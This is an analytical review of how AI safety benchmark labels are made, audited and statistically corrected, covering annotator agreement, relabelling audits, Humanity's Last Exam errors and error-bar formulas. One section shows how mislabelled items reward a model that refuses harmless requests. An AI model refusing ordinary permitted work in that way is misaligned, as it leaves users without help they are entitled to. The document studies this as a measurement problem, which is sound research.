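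A model that agrees with physicians as much as they agree with each other, or more, is not necessarily as good as a physician. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) explains why. Two experts rated 60 items on several questions, including how far each one endorsed the user's view, and their kappa for that question was 0.40. Two model judges had kappas between 0.63 and 0.72 against the average of the experts' ratings. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, which makes the average easier to match than either expert alone. The same caution applies to Bentley and colleagues' model judge, which had an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians.

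Raw agreement can also mislead. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether the counsellor's replies in 100 simulated dialogues were harmful. A model's judgements matched theirs 78–87% of the time, which the paper describes as strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39. The dialogues came from categories of unsafe behaviour, so a model that labelled everything harmful would also have had high raw agreement.

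Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but kappa was 0.14 because nearly every item had the same label. Readers need the raw agreement, the kappa and the share of each label to interpret any of them.

A model can also agree well with experts overall but, where the experts disagree, consistently match the same ones. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared three Thai bar examiners with 26 models on 15 exam answers. On ten answers, where the official marking rules were clear, all 29 gave similar marks. On the other five, the rules left room for interpretation, and one examiner marked differently from the other two. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks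 in or near the range of those two, and none consistently gave marks like the third examiner's.

This study is very small and covers essays, not safety judgements. But if safety judges behave the same way, choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts will tend to select one that never sides with the minority. That is a problem if the minority is sometimes right, for instance when only one reviewer recognizes a technical danger.

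### How often models disagree with one another

Models also disagree with one another, even when choosing only between safe and unsafe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label replies from the drugs, weapons and banned substances category of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items.

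If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two models disagree on it, one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, or 5–10%, and any mistakes they share would add to that. The five models were GPT-4o, its smaller version and three small Qwen models, all well behind the current frontier, so newer models may disagree less. BeaverTails also lacks detailed labelling guidelines, so part of the disagreement probably reflects vague instructions.

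One of Choi and colleagues' published examples shows how unstable these judgements can be. The prompt asks for a strategy to profit from delays in currency prices. Gemini and Claude classified the question as fraud, and Qwen classified it as unharmful. All three reversed their classifications when they judged an answer that described such a strategy, so the majority verdict was that the question was harmful but the detailed answer was not.

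A model's score can change considerably depending on the judge. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, graded the same 720 replies to harmful prompts with three automatic judges. GPT-4o labelled 43% of the replies unsafe, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 40%, and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark 33%. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to the HarmBench classifier could therefore report a failure rate almost a quarter lower for the same replies.

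To see which judge was right, two of the researchers labelled 240 replies as safe, harmful or ambiguous. They agreed on 193, with a kappa of 0.70, and settled the rest by discussion. Their final labels were ambiguous for 108 replies and safe or harmful for the other 132. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those 132, Llama Guard on 102 and the HarmBench classifier on 88.

The best match rate was 78%, on replies that people considered clear. But Park and colleagues deliberately included extra replies on which the automatic judges disagreed, so the judges would probably do better on a typical set. The difference between 103 and 102 is far too small to rank the top two. The most useful result may be that two people who could discuss each case found no clear answer for 45% of the replies, which is striking even in a sample chosen to be hard.

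### Is disagreement noise or information?

Many benchmark builders treat disagreement as noise. They take a majority vote or drop the item, assuming that a careful reviewer would have found the right answer. Trident-Bench applies this approach strictly by requiring unanimity, while Choi and colleagues apply it more loosely by requiring two models to choose the same category.

The computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against this view in a 2015 article on what they called the myths of human annotation. According to Borgohain and Mariathas's summary, Aroyo and Welty held that disagreement can come from ambiguous content, incomplete guidelines or differences between labellers. A single "true" label discards this information. In a safety benchmark, builders might learn from a split vote that a rule is unclear or that a reply would harm some users and not others.

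Researchers built DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations, to preserve this information. In the version that Oesterling and colleagues studied, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations, and safety experts supplied a reference label. A panel this large can show whether a reply divides people evenly or has only a few dissenters. Three reviewers are too few to show this, because even if 90% of all qualified people would call a prompt harmful, three chosen at random will split about 27% of the time.

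Oesterling and colleagues used the ratings to infer the rules each person seemed to follow, and found some support for both sides of the argument. Some people had misunderstood the task and labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. It would be a mistake to treat those labels as a valuable perspective.

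Other raters had exposed a gap in the instructions, which didn't cover how to judge a chatbot that changed the subject when a user said something objectionable. The experts called such replies safe, but some raters thought the chatbot should have objected.

A third kind of disagreement seemed to follow differences between groups of raters, a pattern that a majority vote would hide. For example, raters with a college education were more likely to object when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, apparently because they saw it as medical advice. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that education caused the difference, and 350 conversations are too few to conclude much about any group.

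The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause, which builders ignore if they drop every disputed item. They should retrain people who misread the instructions and rewrite rules that are unclear. If people understand the rule and still disagree about what is harmful, the builders have to choose whose judgement the benchmark will follow, and they should state that choice.

### What happens when builders drop disputed items

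An invented example shows how much dropping disputed items can change a benchmark. Suppose the builders start with 1,000 candidate prompts. Each expert has a 98% chance of voting "harmful" on 800 clear-cut prompts and a 60% chance on the other 200, which are contested. Three experts vote independently on each prompt, and the builders keep it only if all three vote "harmful".

| | All candidates | After the unanimous vote |
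|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 800 | 753 |
| Contested prompts | 200 | 43 |
| Contested share | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that two new experts agree on a prompt | 87% | 94% |

Agreement rises from 87% to 94% although no expert has become any better at the task.

The filter also hides much of the value of expertise. Suppose that specialists and generalists do equally well on plain prompts, but specialists label 85% of contested prompts correctly and generalists only 60%. Specialists would lead by five percentage points on the full set but by about 1.4 points on the filtered one. Researchers who used the filtered set might conclude that experts are hardly worth paying for, even though the builders had removed most of the prompts on which experts do better.

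Something like this may have happened in ExpGuardMix before any expert saw the items. About two-thirds of the prompts that the model vote removed were about healthcare. Some of these were probably badly worded, but in others a doctor might have seen something the models missed.

Builders still have a good reason to remove disputed items. A pass-or-fail test needs an answer key, and if half of psychiatrists would accept a reply, failing the model for it is arbitrary. Each such item adds noise to the score and doesn't clearly show the developer what to fix. The improvement in VERA-MH suggests that much disagreement comes from vague questions, which builders can rewrite before discarding anything.

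These arguments justify keeping disputed items out of the main score, but builders don't have to discard them. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for cases on which experts agree and cases on which they don't. Failing a clear case is a mistake, but a model that fails a disputed case may only have sided with a minority of doctors.

A separate set of disputed items would need more votes per item, because a two-to-one split is weak evidence of real controversy. In the invented example, the builders would discard about 204 prompts. At 5 dollars per specialist check, seven more votes on each would cost about 7,100 dollars, roughly half the 15,000 dollars they spent on the first three. With ten votes per prompt, they could restore most of the 47 plain prompts they had discarded because of a stray vote, and publish the other 157 or so with the votes attached.

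## Audits: what a second look finds in published labels

Researchers usually measure agreement while they are building a benchmark or testing a judge. An audit comes later, when someone rechecks labels that are already in use. Audit results are easy to misread because the auditors may have defined harm differently from the original labellers, and they often choose the hardest items instead of a random sample.

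An early audit shows how much the definition of "harmless" matters. In 2022 Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers use to train models to prefer some replies over others. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and marked the more harmful of each pair. The other reply was recorded as preferred. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) labelled 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 preferred replies by hand. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

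Under the instructions, the less harmful reply was the correct choice even when both were harmful, so that 43.7% isn't a label error rate. The problem arises when later users read "less harmful" as "harmless". By 2024, developers had trained more than 200 models on this dataset. Anthropic also left harm undefined so that workers would try a wide range of requests, and one worker asked what the chatbot would write with alphabet soup. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest because the chatbots of 2022 were far weaker than current ones.

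### Relabelling the hardest WildGuardMix prompts

A more recent audit covers WildGuardMix, whose training labels came mostly from models. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 of the dataset's training prompts as safe or harmful. Of these prompts, 72.5% kept their original label, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe.

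The six annotators were university students with bachelor's degrees and coursework in natural language processing. They had no stated training in law, medicine or any other domain where harm might be hard to recognise. They couldn't see the old labels, which makes this a fairer test than the finance check on ExpGuardMix. For each prompt they wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted, then chose one of four labels from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", which the researchers reduced to two. The median time per prompt was 57 seconds, and most prompts had only one annotator.

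Ferrao and colleagues chose difficult prompts. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix's English training data, ran them on the rest and selected prompts to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning they were written to get past a model's safeguards. The 27.5% disagreement rate therefore applies to borderline prompts and is a poor guide to the whole dataset. The disagreements cover about 351 prompts, or 0.4% of the 86,759 training items. That share is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because the audit gives no information about the other labels.

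Even on these borderline prompts, a new label isn't necessarily more accurate than the old one. One annotator marked a request for an insult about a hairy back as "completely harmful", but another careful reader could easily call it a harmless joke. The students' kappa was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one of them read. If about half the prompts were harmful, two students would have agreed on about 78% of the prompts, only slightly more often than a student agreed with the old label.

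A rough calculation separates the students' mistakes from the old labels' mistakes. Suppose that every prompt has a right answer and that all errors are independent. If one labeller is wrong with probability $a$ and another with probability $b$, they disagree with probability

$$d = a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

Two students who disagree on 22.5% of prompts would each be wrong on about 13%. For the old labels to disagree with a student on 27.5%, they would have to be wrong on about 20%. The old labels would still be worse than the students', but by much less than the headline figure suggests. Some of these prompts probably have no right answer, in which case the calculation overstates both error rates.

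Ferrao and colleagues also tested the students' labels by training a classifier on the same prompts twice, once with each set of labels. On other data, the classifier's F1 was 0.800 with the old labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. The students' labels seem to be better, but replacing more than a quarter of the labels raised the score only slightly.

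Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues infer that disguised requests fool automatic labellers more than people. That is plausible, although asking students to state the user's real aim may also have made them more suspicious of contrived wording.

A more serious problem is that the selection method would miss consistent mistakes in WildGuardMix's labels. The classifiers that picked the prompts were trained on those labels, so they would repeat such mistakes with confidence. The affected requests would then fall outside the 35–65% range, and no student would see them.

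### Seven hand-labelling mistakes in Bloom

People also make labelling mistakes on small sets they write themselves. Bloom is a Stanford University app whose chatbot encourages users to exercise. Its developers built filters to catch harmful replies, such as advice to train through an injury or encouragement of disordered eating. To test the filters, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2026) asked ten outside researchers to write ten labelled examples each, half safe and half harmful. The team then reread the 100 examples and judged that seven had the wrong label, all of them harmful replies that the writers had labelled safe.

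The mistakes came from misunderstanding difficult cases. Jörke and colleagues call the writers experts at one point, but don't describe any training in exercise or mental health. A different group, including a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology and a former health coach, helped define the categories of harm. The seven errors may therefore show how capable people apply a rule that others wrote, which isn't quite the same as an error rate for domain specialists.

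If the 100 examples were a random sample, seven errors would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The published scores also imply that four of the seven errors were in the mental health category, which had only ten examples labelled safe.

Jörke and colleagues themselves corrected the labels in a test of their own filter. The filter was 85% accurate with the original labels and 91% with the corrected ones, so about two-fifths of its apparent mistakes disappeared. People who review a test after seeing the results will naturally look hardest at items their system got "wrong". But the published scores suggest that the filter missed one of the four relabelled mental health examples, so at least one correction counted against it. The researchers reported both sets of scores and released the data, so others can judge the changes.

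A second reader would probably have caught most of these errors before the test. Each researcher labelled their own examples, and a writer who meant a reply to be safe can easily miss that it isn't.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

There seem to be no large independent audits of expert-written safety benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has had several, but it tests academic knowledge and contains no harmful prompts or refusals, so its error rates can't be applied to safety labels. The audits are still useful evidence about expert review in general, because almost everyone who worked on the exam was highly qualified.

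The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and were read by reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. But under their instructions, reviewers had only three to five minutes per question and did not need to check a solution that would take longer. Their main job was to decide whether a question was suitable, and an unsuitable question is much easier to spot than a wrong answer.

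The selection process also favoured wrong answers. According to the organisers' later account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and about 13,000 went to human review because leading models had failed them. A model will nearly always fail a question whose official answer is wrong. If 3% of the attempts, or 2,100, had wrong official answers and all of them passed this test, they would make up 16% of the questions sent to reviewers. The organisers also offered $500,000 in prizes, which gave contributors a strong reason to find questions the models could not answer.

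In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis and found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse's reviewers objected that people have only ever made a few atoms of oganesson and that it may not be a gas.

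For their own check, the organisers had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They then removed or revised questions with faults like those found in the sample, and repeated the exercise on another 200. The students, organisers and question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The resulting estimate of the "expert disagreement rate" was 15.4%. For biology, chemistry and health the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

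Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many people had to object. The organisers reasonably argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may not know the old paper that supports an answer. However, the question's writer takes part in the discussion and has an interest in defending the question. Even 18% is a lot of disputed answers for an exam whose answers are supposed to be unambiguous.

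Two later checks covered other parts of the exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had wrong or physically impossible reference answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and written solution, while several models tried each question eight times. If a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and internal experts chose the final version.

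| Check | What it covered | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology questions | Human reviewers with AI tools | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Organisers, general audit | 200 questions in each of two rounds | Students, then organisers and question writers | 15.4% disputed |
| Organisers, targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health questions | Several reviewers | About 18% disputed, or 25% with one dissenter |
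| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | The study's researchers | 16 wrong or unphysical answers |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | Outside and internal experts, with models | 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The share of correct answers was higher than the 27% in the last row, because Zhai and colleagues also revised questions whose only fault was in the written solution, which scoring ignores. Other revised questions had formatting errors, which made up nearly 95% of the faults in the wording of computer science questions. Many of the 689 uncertain questions may be good but need knowledge that the team lacked.

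Their model scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, a gain of 38 points, on text-only questions with a revised wording or answer. Its accuracy on all text-only questions rose by about 10 points. If the whole gain came from the revised questions, they would make up about 26% of the text-only set. The scores of four other models imply almost exactly the same share.

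The gains don't prove that every revision was right. The experts had seen the models' answers, which may have biased some corrections towards what models tend to say. The team also came from Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, though Qwen gained about eight points, no more than its competitors.

Checking a safety label is usually much easier than solving a graduate physics problem, and each Trident-Bench reviewer judged the label itself with the rule on screen, so there is no reason to expect error rates this high in that benchmark. But SafetyFlow keeps only prompts that make some model fail, and this filter can favour wrong labels in the same way as the exam's selection process.

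### When a correct prompt label predicts little

An audit can confirm that a prompt is harmful without showing whether models will give harmful replies to it. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts from four public sources to seven open models and had an LLM judge label the replies. They dropped 56 unclear cases, which left 41,944 prompt-reply pairs. The judge labeled 1,535 of the replies (3.7%) harmful, although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious.

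Only 509 prompts made at least one model fail. Of these, 159 made exactly one model fail and 18 made all seven fail. Prompt labels and reply labels matched for 50.5% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.06, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that a prompt label can't predict which model will fail.

That is right, but the kappa makes prompt labels look more useless than they are. The published totals are enough to estimate how the harmful replies were divided between the two kinds of prompt:

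| | Harmful replies | Safe replies | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts labelled malicious** | about 1,480 | about 20,730 | 6.7% |
| **Prompts labelled benign** | about 55 | about 19,680 | 0.3% |

About 96% of the harmful replies came from prompts labeled malicious, and these prompts were more than twenty times as likely as other prompts to get a harmful reply. Kappa is close to zero because the models answered most malicious prompts safely. These safe replies are successes for the models and aren't evidence against the labels.

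The finding matters more for developers who block every prompt that looks harmful. In this collection, blocking those prompts would have prevented about 14 safe replies for each harmful one, though some of the safe replies were refusals, whose loss would matter little to the user.

Several features of the study limit how far it applies to benchmarks. The labels for 84% of the malicious prompts came from datasets about attempts to manipulate a system, and many such attempts don't ask for anything dangerous. The seven models were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and frontier models may fail on different prompts. The count of harmful replies also depends on the judge. In 1,050 pairs that two people checked, the judge marked 163 replies as harmful, the first person marked 161, and the second marked 103. By the second person's standard, the total of 1,535 harmful replies might be closer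 to 970.

Still, builders could probably spend expert time better. At 5 dollars per specialist check, three votes on each of the 3,178 malicious prompts would cost about 47,700 dollars. Even if all 509 prompts that exposed a failure were among them, that would be about 94 dollars for each of the 509, and at least 84% of the certified prompts would have exposed no failure in any of these models. Having one specialist read each of the 1,535 replies that the judge labeled harmful would cost about 7,700 dollars. For another 5,000 dollars, specialists could check a random 1,000 of the remaining replies for harm that the judge had missed.

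Experts would still need to check some prompts, because a judge can't tell a failure from ordinary help without a label that shows whether the model should have refused. But a builder could run several models first, then ask experts for three votes on each prompt that made at least one model fail and one vote on each of the others. This would put the most careful review where the audits of Humanity's Last Exam suggest wrong labels are most common. Hui and colleagues did nearly the opposite with Trident-Bench, where most of the human review came before any testing.

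### Slips, misread rules and repeated mistakes

The audits only partly support the common claim that people make scattered mistakes and models make systematic ones. All seven errors in Bloom went in the same direction, and most were in one category, so they would not have cancelled out in a larger test. The faults in Humanity's Last Exam also varied by subject. In WildGuardMix, by contrast, the students changed labels in both directions at fairly similar rates.

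A clearer difference is that a model's mistake can spread further than a human reviewer's. If a reviewer misreads a rule, the error affects only the items they see, and a colleague who reads the rule correctly can object. A model that misapplies a rule will probably do so on every similar prompt, and other models may make the same mistake. ExpGuardMix classes a question about a routine wrist test as harmful, and this could therefore be one of many similar errors.

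Repeated errors can be hard to find with a general audit. Suppose a model always mislabels one kind of request, which makes up 1% of WildGuardMix's training set. That would be about 870 wrong labels, but an audit of 500 random items would contain only about five of them, and the auditors might well take these for unrelated slips. They would have a better chance of finding the pattern if they sorted the disagreements by topic and then read more items of the same kind. Once the pattern is found, the builders can easily fix it by rewriting the instructions and running the model again, whereas a human reviewer's slips have to be found one at a time.

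Models can also help find human mistakes. Before Zhai and colleagues corrected Humanity's Last Exam, models were often confident in answers that were wrong according to the official key. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the key was changed. A builder with a limited budget could therefore start by rechecking items where several strong models confidently give answers that differ from the human label.

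Using models to flag label errors works less well when the labels are machine-made, because models that share a mistake won't flag it. To find shared mistakes, people would have to read a random sample of the items that the models labelled the same way, without seeing those labels. GuardZoo sent only disputed items to people, and the students who relabelled WildGuardMix saw only prompts for which classifier predictions were uncertain. The bank employees who checked ExpGuardMix did read the undisputed finance items, but they could see the models' answers.

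## The statistics of few expert labels and many automatic ones

An audit can estimate how many of a benchmark's labels are wrong, but builders also need to know how much those errors matter. A small benchmark gives an imprecise failure rate because the result depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in it. The failure rate from a large benchmark with some wrong labels is precise but biased. Builders can compare the two problems with a few formulas.

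### Margins of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions its builders could have asked. Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of all such prompts, and the benchmark has $n$ independent prompts with correct labels. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

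The measured rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ about 95% of the time. The table assumes a true failure rate of 5%.

| Correctly labelled prompts | Expected failures | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | ±4.3 |
| 500 | 25 | ±1.9 |
| 2,635 (the size of Trident-Bench) | 132 | ±0.8 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | ±0.2 |

Going from 2,635 prompts to 50,000 multiplies the size by 19 but makes the margin only about four times smaller.

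Comparisons between two models are more precise if both answer the same prompts, because a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If both models fail about 5% of the time and their results correlate at 0.5, a tester with 2,635 shared prompts would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 percentage points. With a separate set of 2,635 prompts for each model, the difference would have to be 1.7 points for the same chance of detection.

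Miller calculates that 969 questions would be enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The scores in that example vary more than rare failures do. With the 5% failure rate and 0.5 correlation assumed above, about 410 prompts would be enough to detect the same difference, so 500 good prompts can support a fair comparison.

Testers can also give a model each prompt several times and average the results. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from very easy to very hard, asking twice removes a third of the variance, and no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds. Repeating prompts suits a hand-checked benchmark because it needs no new prompts, although it produces more replies to grade.

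### What wrong labels add

Suppose that a share $e$ of the prompts labelled harmful is in fact harmless, and that the tested model answers a share $a$ of those. A grader who trusts the labels will count each of these answers as a failure, so

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-e)\,p + e\,a$$

The measured rate is too high by $e(a-p)$. If $p$ is 5%, $a$ is 95% and $e$ is 2%, the measured rate is 6.8%, which is 1.8 points too high however many prompts the benchmark has. With 50,000 prompts, the 95% interval would run from 6.6% to 7.0% and exclude the true rate of 5%.

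The assumed 95% is near the top of the plausible range, because the tested model may also refuse harmless requests that the labeller marked as harmful. If the model answered only half of these requests, the excess would be 0.9 points.

The root-mean-square error puts both problems on one scale by combining chance variation with constant bias. For an unlimited set with wrong labels, only the bias remains. For a correctly labelled set, only the chance variation counts. The two sets are equally accurate on average when

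$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{e^2(a-p)^2} = \frac{0.0475}{0.018^2} \approx 147$$

So 147 correctly labelled prompts would give as accurate an estimate as an unlimited number of prompts of which 2% are mislabelled. Neither estimate is good, since the margin with 147 prompts is ±3.5 points. The break-even size depends heavily on the share of wrong labels, as the next table shows for the same $p$ and $a$.

| Share of "harmful" prompts that are harmless | Excess in the measured rate | Correct labels that match an unlimited set |
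|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.45 points | 2,346 |
| 1% | 0.9 points | 586 |
| 2% | 1.8 points | 147 |
| 5% | 4.5 points | 23 |

In DiagSafe, for instance, human reviewers rejected 3.6% of the sampled prompts. If all the rejected prompts were harmless, the break-even size would be about 45.

Experts make mistakes too, so both expert-checked and automatically labelled sets usually contain some wrong labels. If 1% of the labels were wrong in an expert-checked set of 2,635 prompts, its root-mean-square error would be about 1.0 point. An automatically labelled set of 50,000 would have an error of 1.8 points if 2% of its labels were wrong, but 0.9 points if 1% were. On this measure, expert checking is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate, because otherwise it produces a smaller benchmark with the same bias.

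The formula does not account for the opposite mistake, in which labellers miss a harmful prompt such as the "haircuts" request. No analysis of the remaining items can reveal such omissions.

### How wrong labels reward refusal

When a harmless prompt is mislabelled as harmful, a model can only get a good mark by refusing it. The next table compares two invented models on a benchmark where 2% of the prompts are mislabelled.

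| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate on harmful prompts | 4% | 5% |
| Share of harmless prompts answered | 95% | 30% |
| Measured failure rate | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Model A is safer and more helpful, but Model B scores better. The ranking reverses whenever A's true lead is smaller than $\frac{e}{1-e}(a_A - a_B)$, which is about 1.3 points here.

Real models usually differ less in how often they refuse. In FORTRESS, the most cautious model refused 22% of the harmless prompts. If another model refused 2%, mislabelling 2% of the prompts could reverse a true lead of up to about 0.4 percentage points. If two models answer mislabelled prompts equally often, those prompts add the same amount to both failure rates, and the measured gap is just 2% smaller than the true gap. A large set with some wrong labels can therefore rank models that refuse at similar rates well, even if it overstates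 every model's failure rate.

Wrong labels can do more damage in a test of guard models, whose task is labelling. Suppose a model labels 100 prompts as harmful or harmless and gets 80 right. One guard model gets the same 80 right plus five more, and another gets the same 80 plus 15 more. Measured against the model's labels, the weaker guard scores 95 and the stronger one 85, because each loses a point whenever it is right and the label is wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the whole ranking reverses when every tested classifier is right wherever the labelling model is right.

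That condition is strict, but the ranking can be wrong when it isn't met. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B to score ten leading models on a general knowledge test, the order changed considerably, even though 79% of those answers were correct. The same could happen on the medical and legal parts of ExpGuardMix's test set, where all the labels come from models released by early 2025 and newer guard models may be more accurate than those labels.

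Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate does not guarantee an accurate score. In the worst case, a judge that labels 90% of replies correctly makes all its mistakes in the same direction, which can make a model's score ten points too high or too low. The scores of two models could then be wrong in opposite directions. In practice, some mistakes will cancel out.

### Where a large set is better

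Developers of a very safe model need to know how rare its failures are. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests may still fail up to 3% of the time. Passing 2,635 prompts lowers this upper bound to about 0.11%, and passing 50,000 lowers it to 0.006%. If the judge misses a fifth of all failures, each bound rises by a quarter.

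Large sets are also much better at finding rare failures. If a model fails on one harmful prompt in 10,000, a set of 2,635 prompts has a 23% chance of exposing at least one failure, while a correctly labelled set of 50,000 has a 99% chance.

With 2% of the labels wrong, the larger set would yield about five real failures and 950 false ones. At the assumed $5 per two-minute check, an expert could read all 955 replies for about $4,800, while checking each of the 50,000 prompts once would cost $250,000. A large, noisy set can therefore be good for finding failures even when it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

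Scale also helps when a developer wants results for each type of harm. The law part of Trident-Bench has an average of 17 pairs per rule. If a model passes all 17, its true failure rate on that rule could still be as high as 16%. Differences between rules are just as hard to interpret. If a model had a true failure rate of 5% on each of the 53 law rules, with 17 prompts per rule, it would by chance have a perfect record on about 22 rules and fail at least three prompts, or 18%, on two or three others. A chart of these results would suggest strengths and weaknesses that the model doesn't have.

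To bring the upper bound down to 1% for each of Trident-Bench's 84 rules, builders would need about 300 prompts per rule, or 25,200 in all. Three specialist votes on each prompt would cost $378,000. A team that needs this much detail will probably have to use automatic labels for most of the prompts.

### When prompts resemble one another

All these margins assume independent prompts. If many prompts test the same principle, a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too, so each extra prompt adds less information. For groups of equal size $k$ and a correlation $\rho$ between results within a group, the equivalent number of independent prompts is

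$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The 837 medical prompts in Trident-Bench come from nine principles, an average of 93 each. If we assume a correlation of 0.05 between results for prompts from the same principle, we divide 837 by 1 + 92 × 0.05, or 5.6, so the prompts carry as much information as about 150 independent ones. At a true failure rate of 5%, the margin of error grows from ±1.5 points to ±3.5. Writing more prompts for the same nine principles would barely help, because they can never carry as much information as more than 9/0.05, or 180, independent prompts.

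The next table applies the same assumed correlation to other datasets.

| Dataset | Prompts | Groups | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident-Bench, medicine | 837 | 9 principles | 150 |
| Trident-Bench, finance | 911 | 22 standards | 300 |
| Trident-Bench, law | 887 | 53 rules | 500 |
| SafetyFlow's benchmark | 23,446 | 265 subcategories | 4,400 |
| ExpGuardMix, generated prompts | 22,182 | 2,646 terms | 16,200 |

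The law part of Trident-Bench has more than three times the effective sample size of the medical part, though it is only slightly larger. ExpGuardMix also has a larger effective sample size because it covers many terms. But a single model wrote about ten prompts from each term's encyclopedia summary, so the correlation within those groups may well be higher than 0.05.

The calculation also treats the nine medical principles as a sample from a wider range of topics. That makes sense if the score is meant to describe medical ethics in general. If a developer cares only about those nine principles, differences between them are not sampling error, and the effective sample size of the 837 prompts is larger than 150. Near-duplicates within a principle would still reduce it.

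Miller measured this effect by running Anthropic models on existing tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each reading passage, allowing for groups tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to dividing the number of questions by about nine. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%. Miller's method estimates the correlation directly from the scores and allows it to differ between groups. The simple formula and the random-intercept model in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) both use one value for all groups.

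### Correcting many machine grades with a few expert ones

Instead of choosing between expert and automatic labels, a team can use a few expert labels to estimate and remove the machine's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average machine label on a large set. They then add the average gap between expert and machine labels on a small random sample. For a failure rate, the estimate is

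$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

Here $f$ is the machine's grade and $y$ the expert's, with 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. The machine grades $N$ replies alone, and both grade another $n$. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{y-f}^2}{n}$$

When $N$ is large, precision depends mostly on how much the gap between expert and machine labels varies from reply to reply. If the machine is always too strict by the same amount, the correction removes the whole error.

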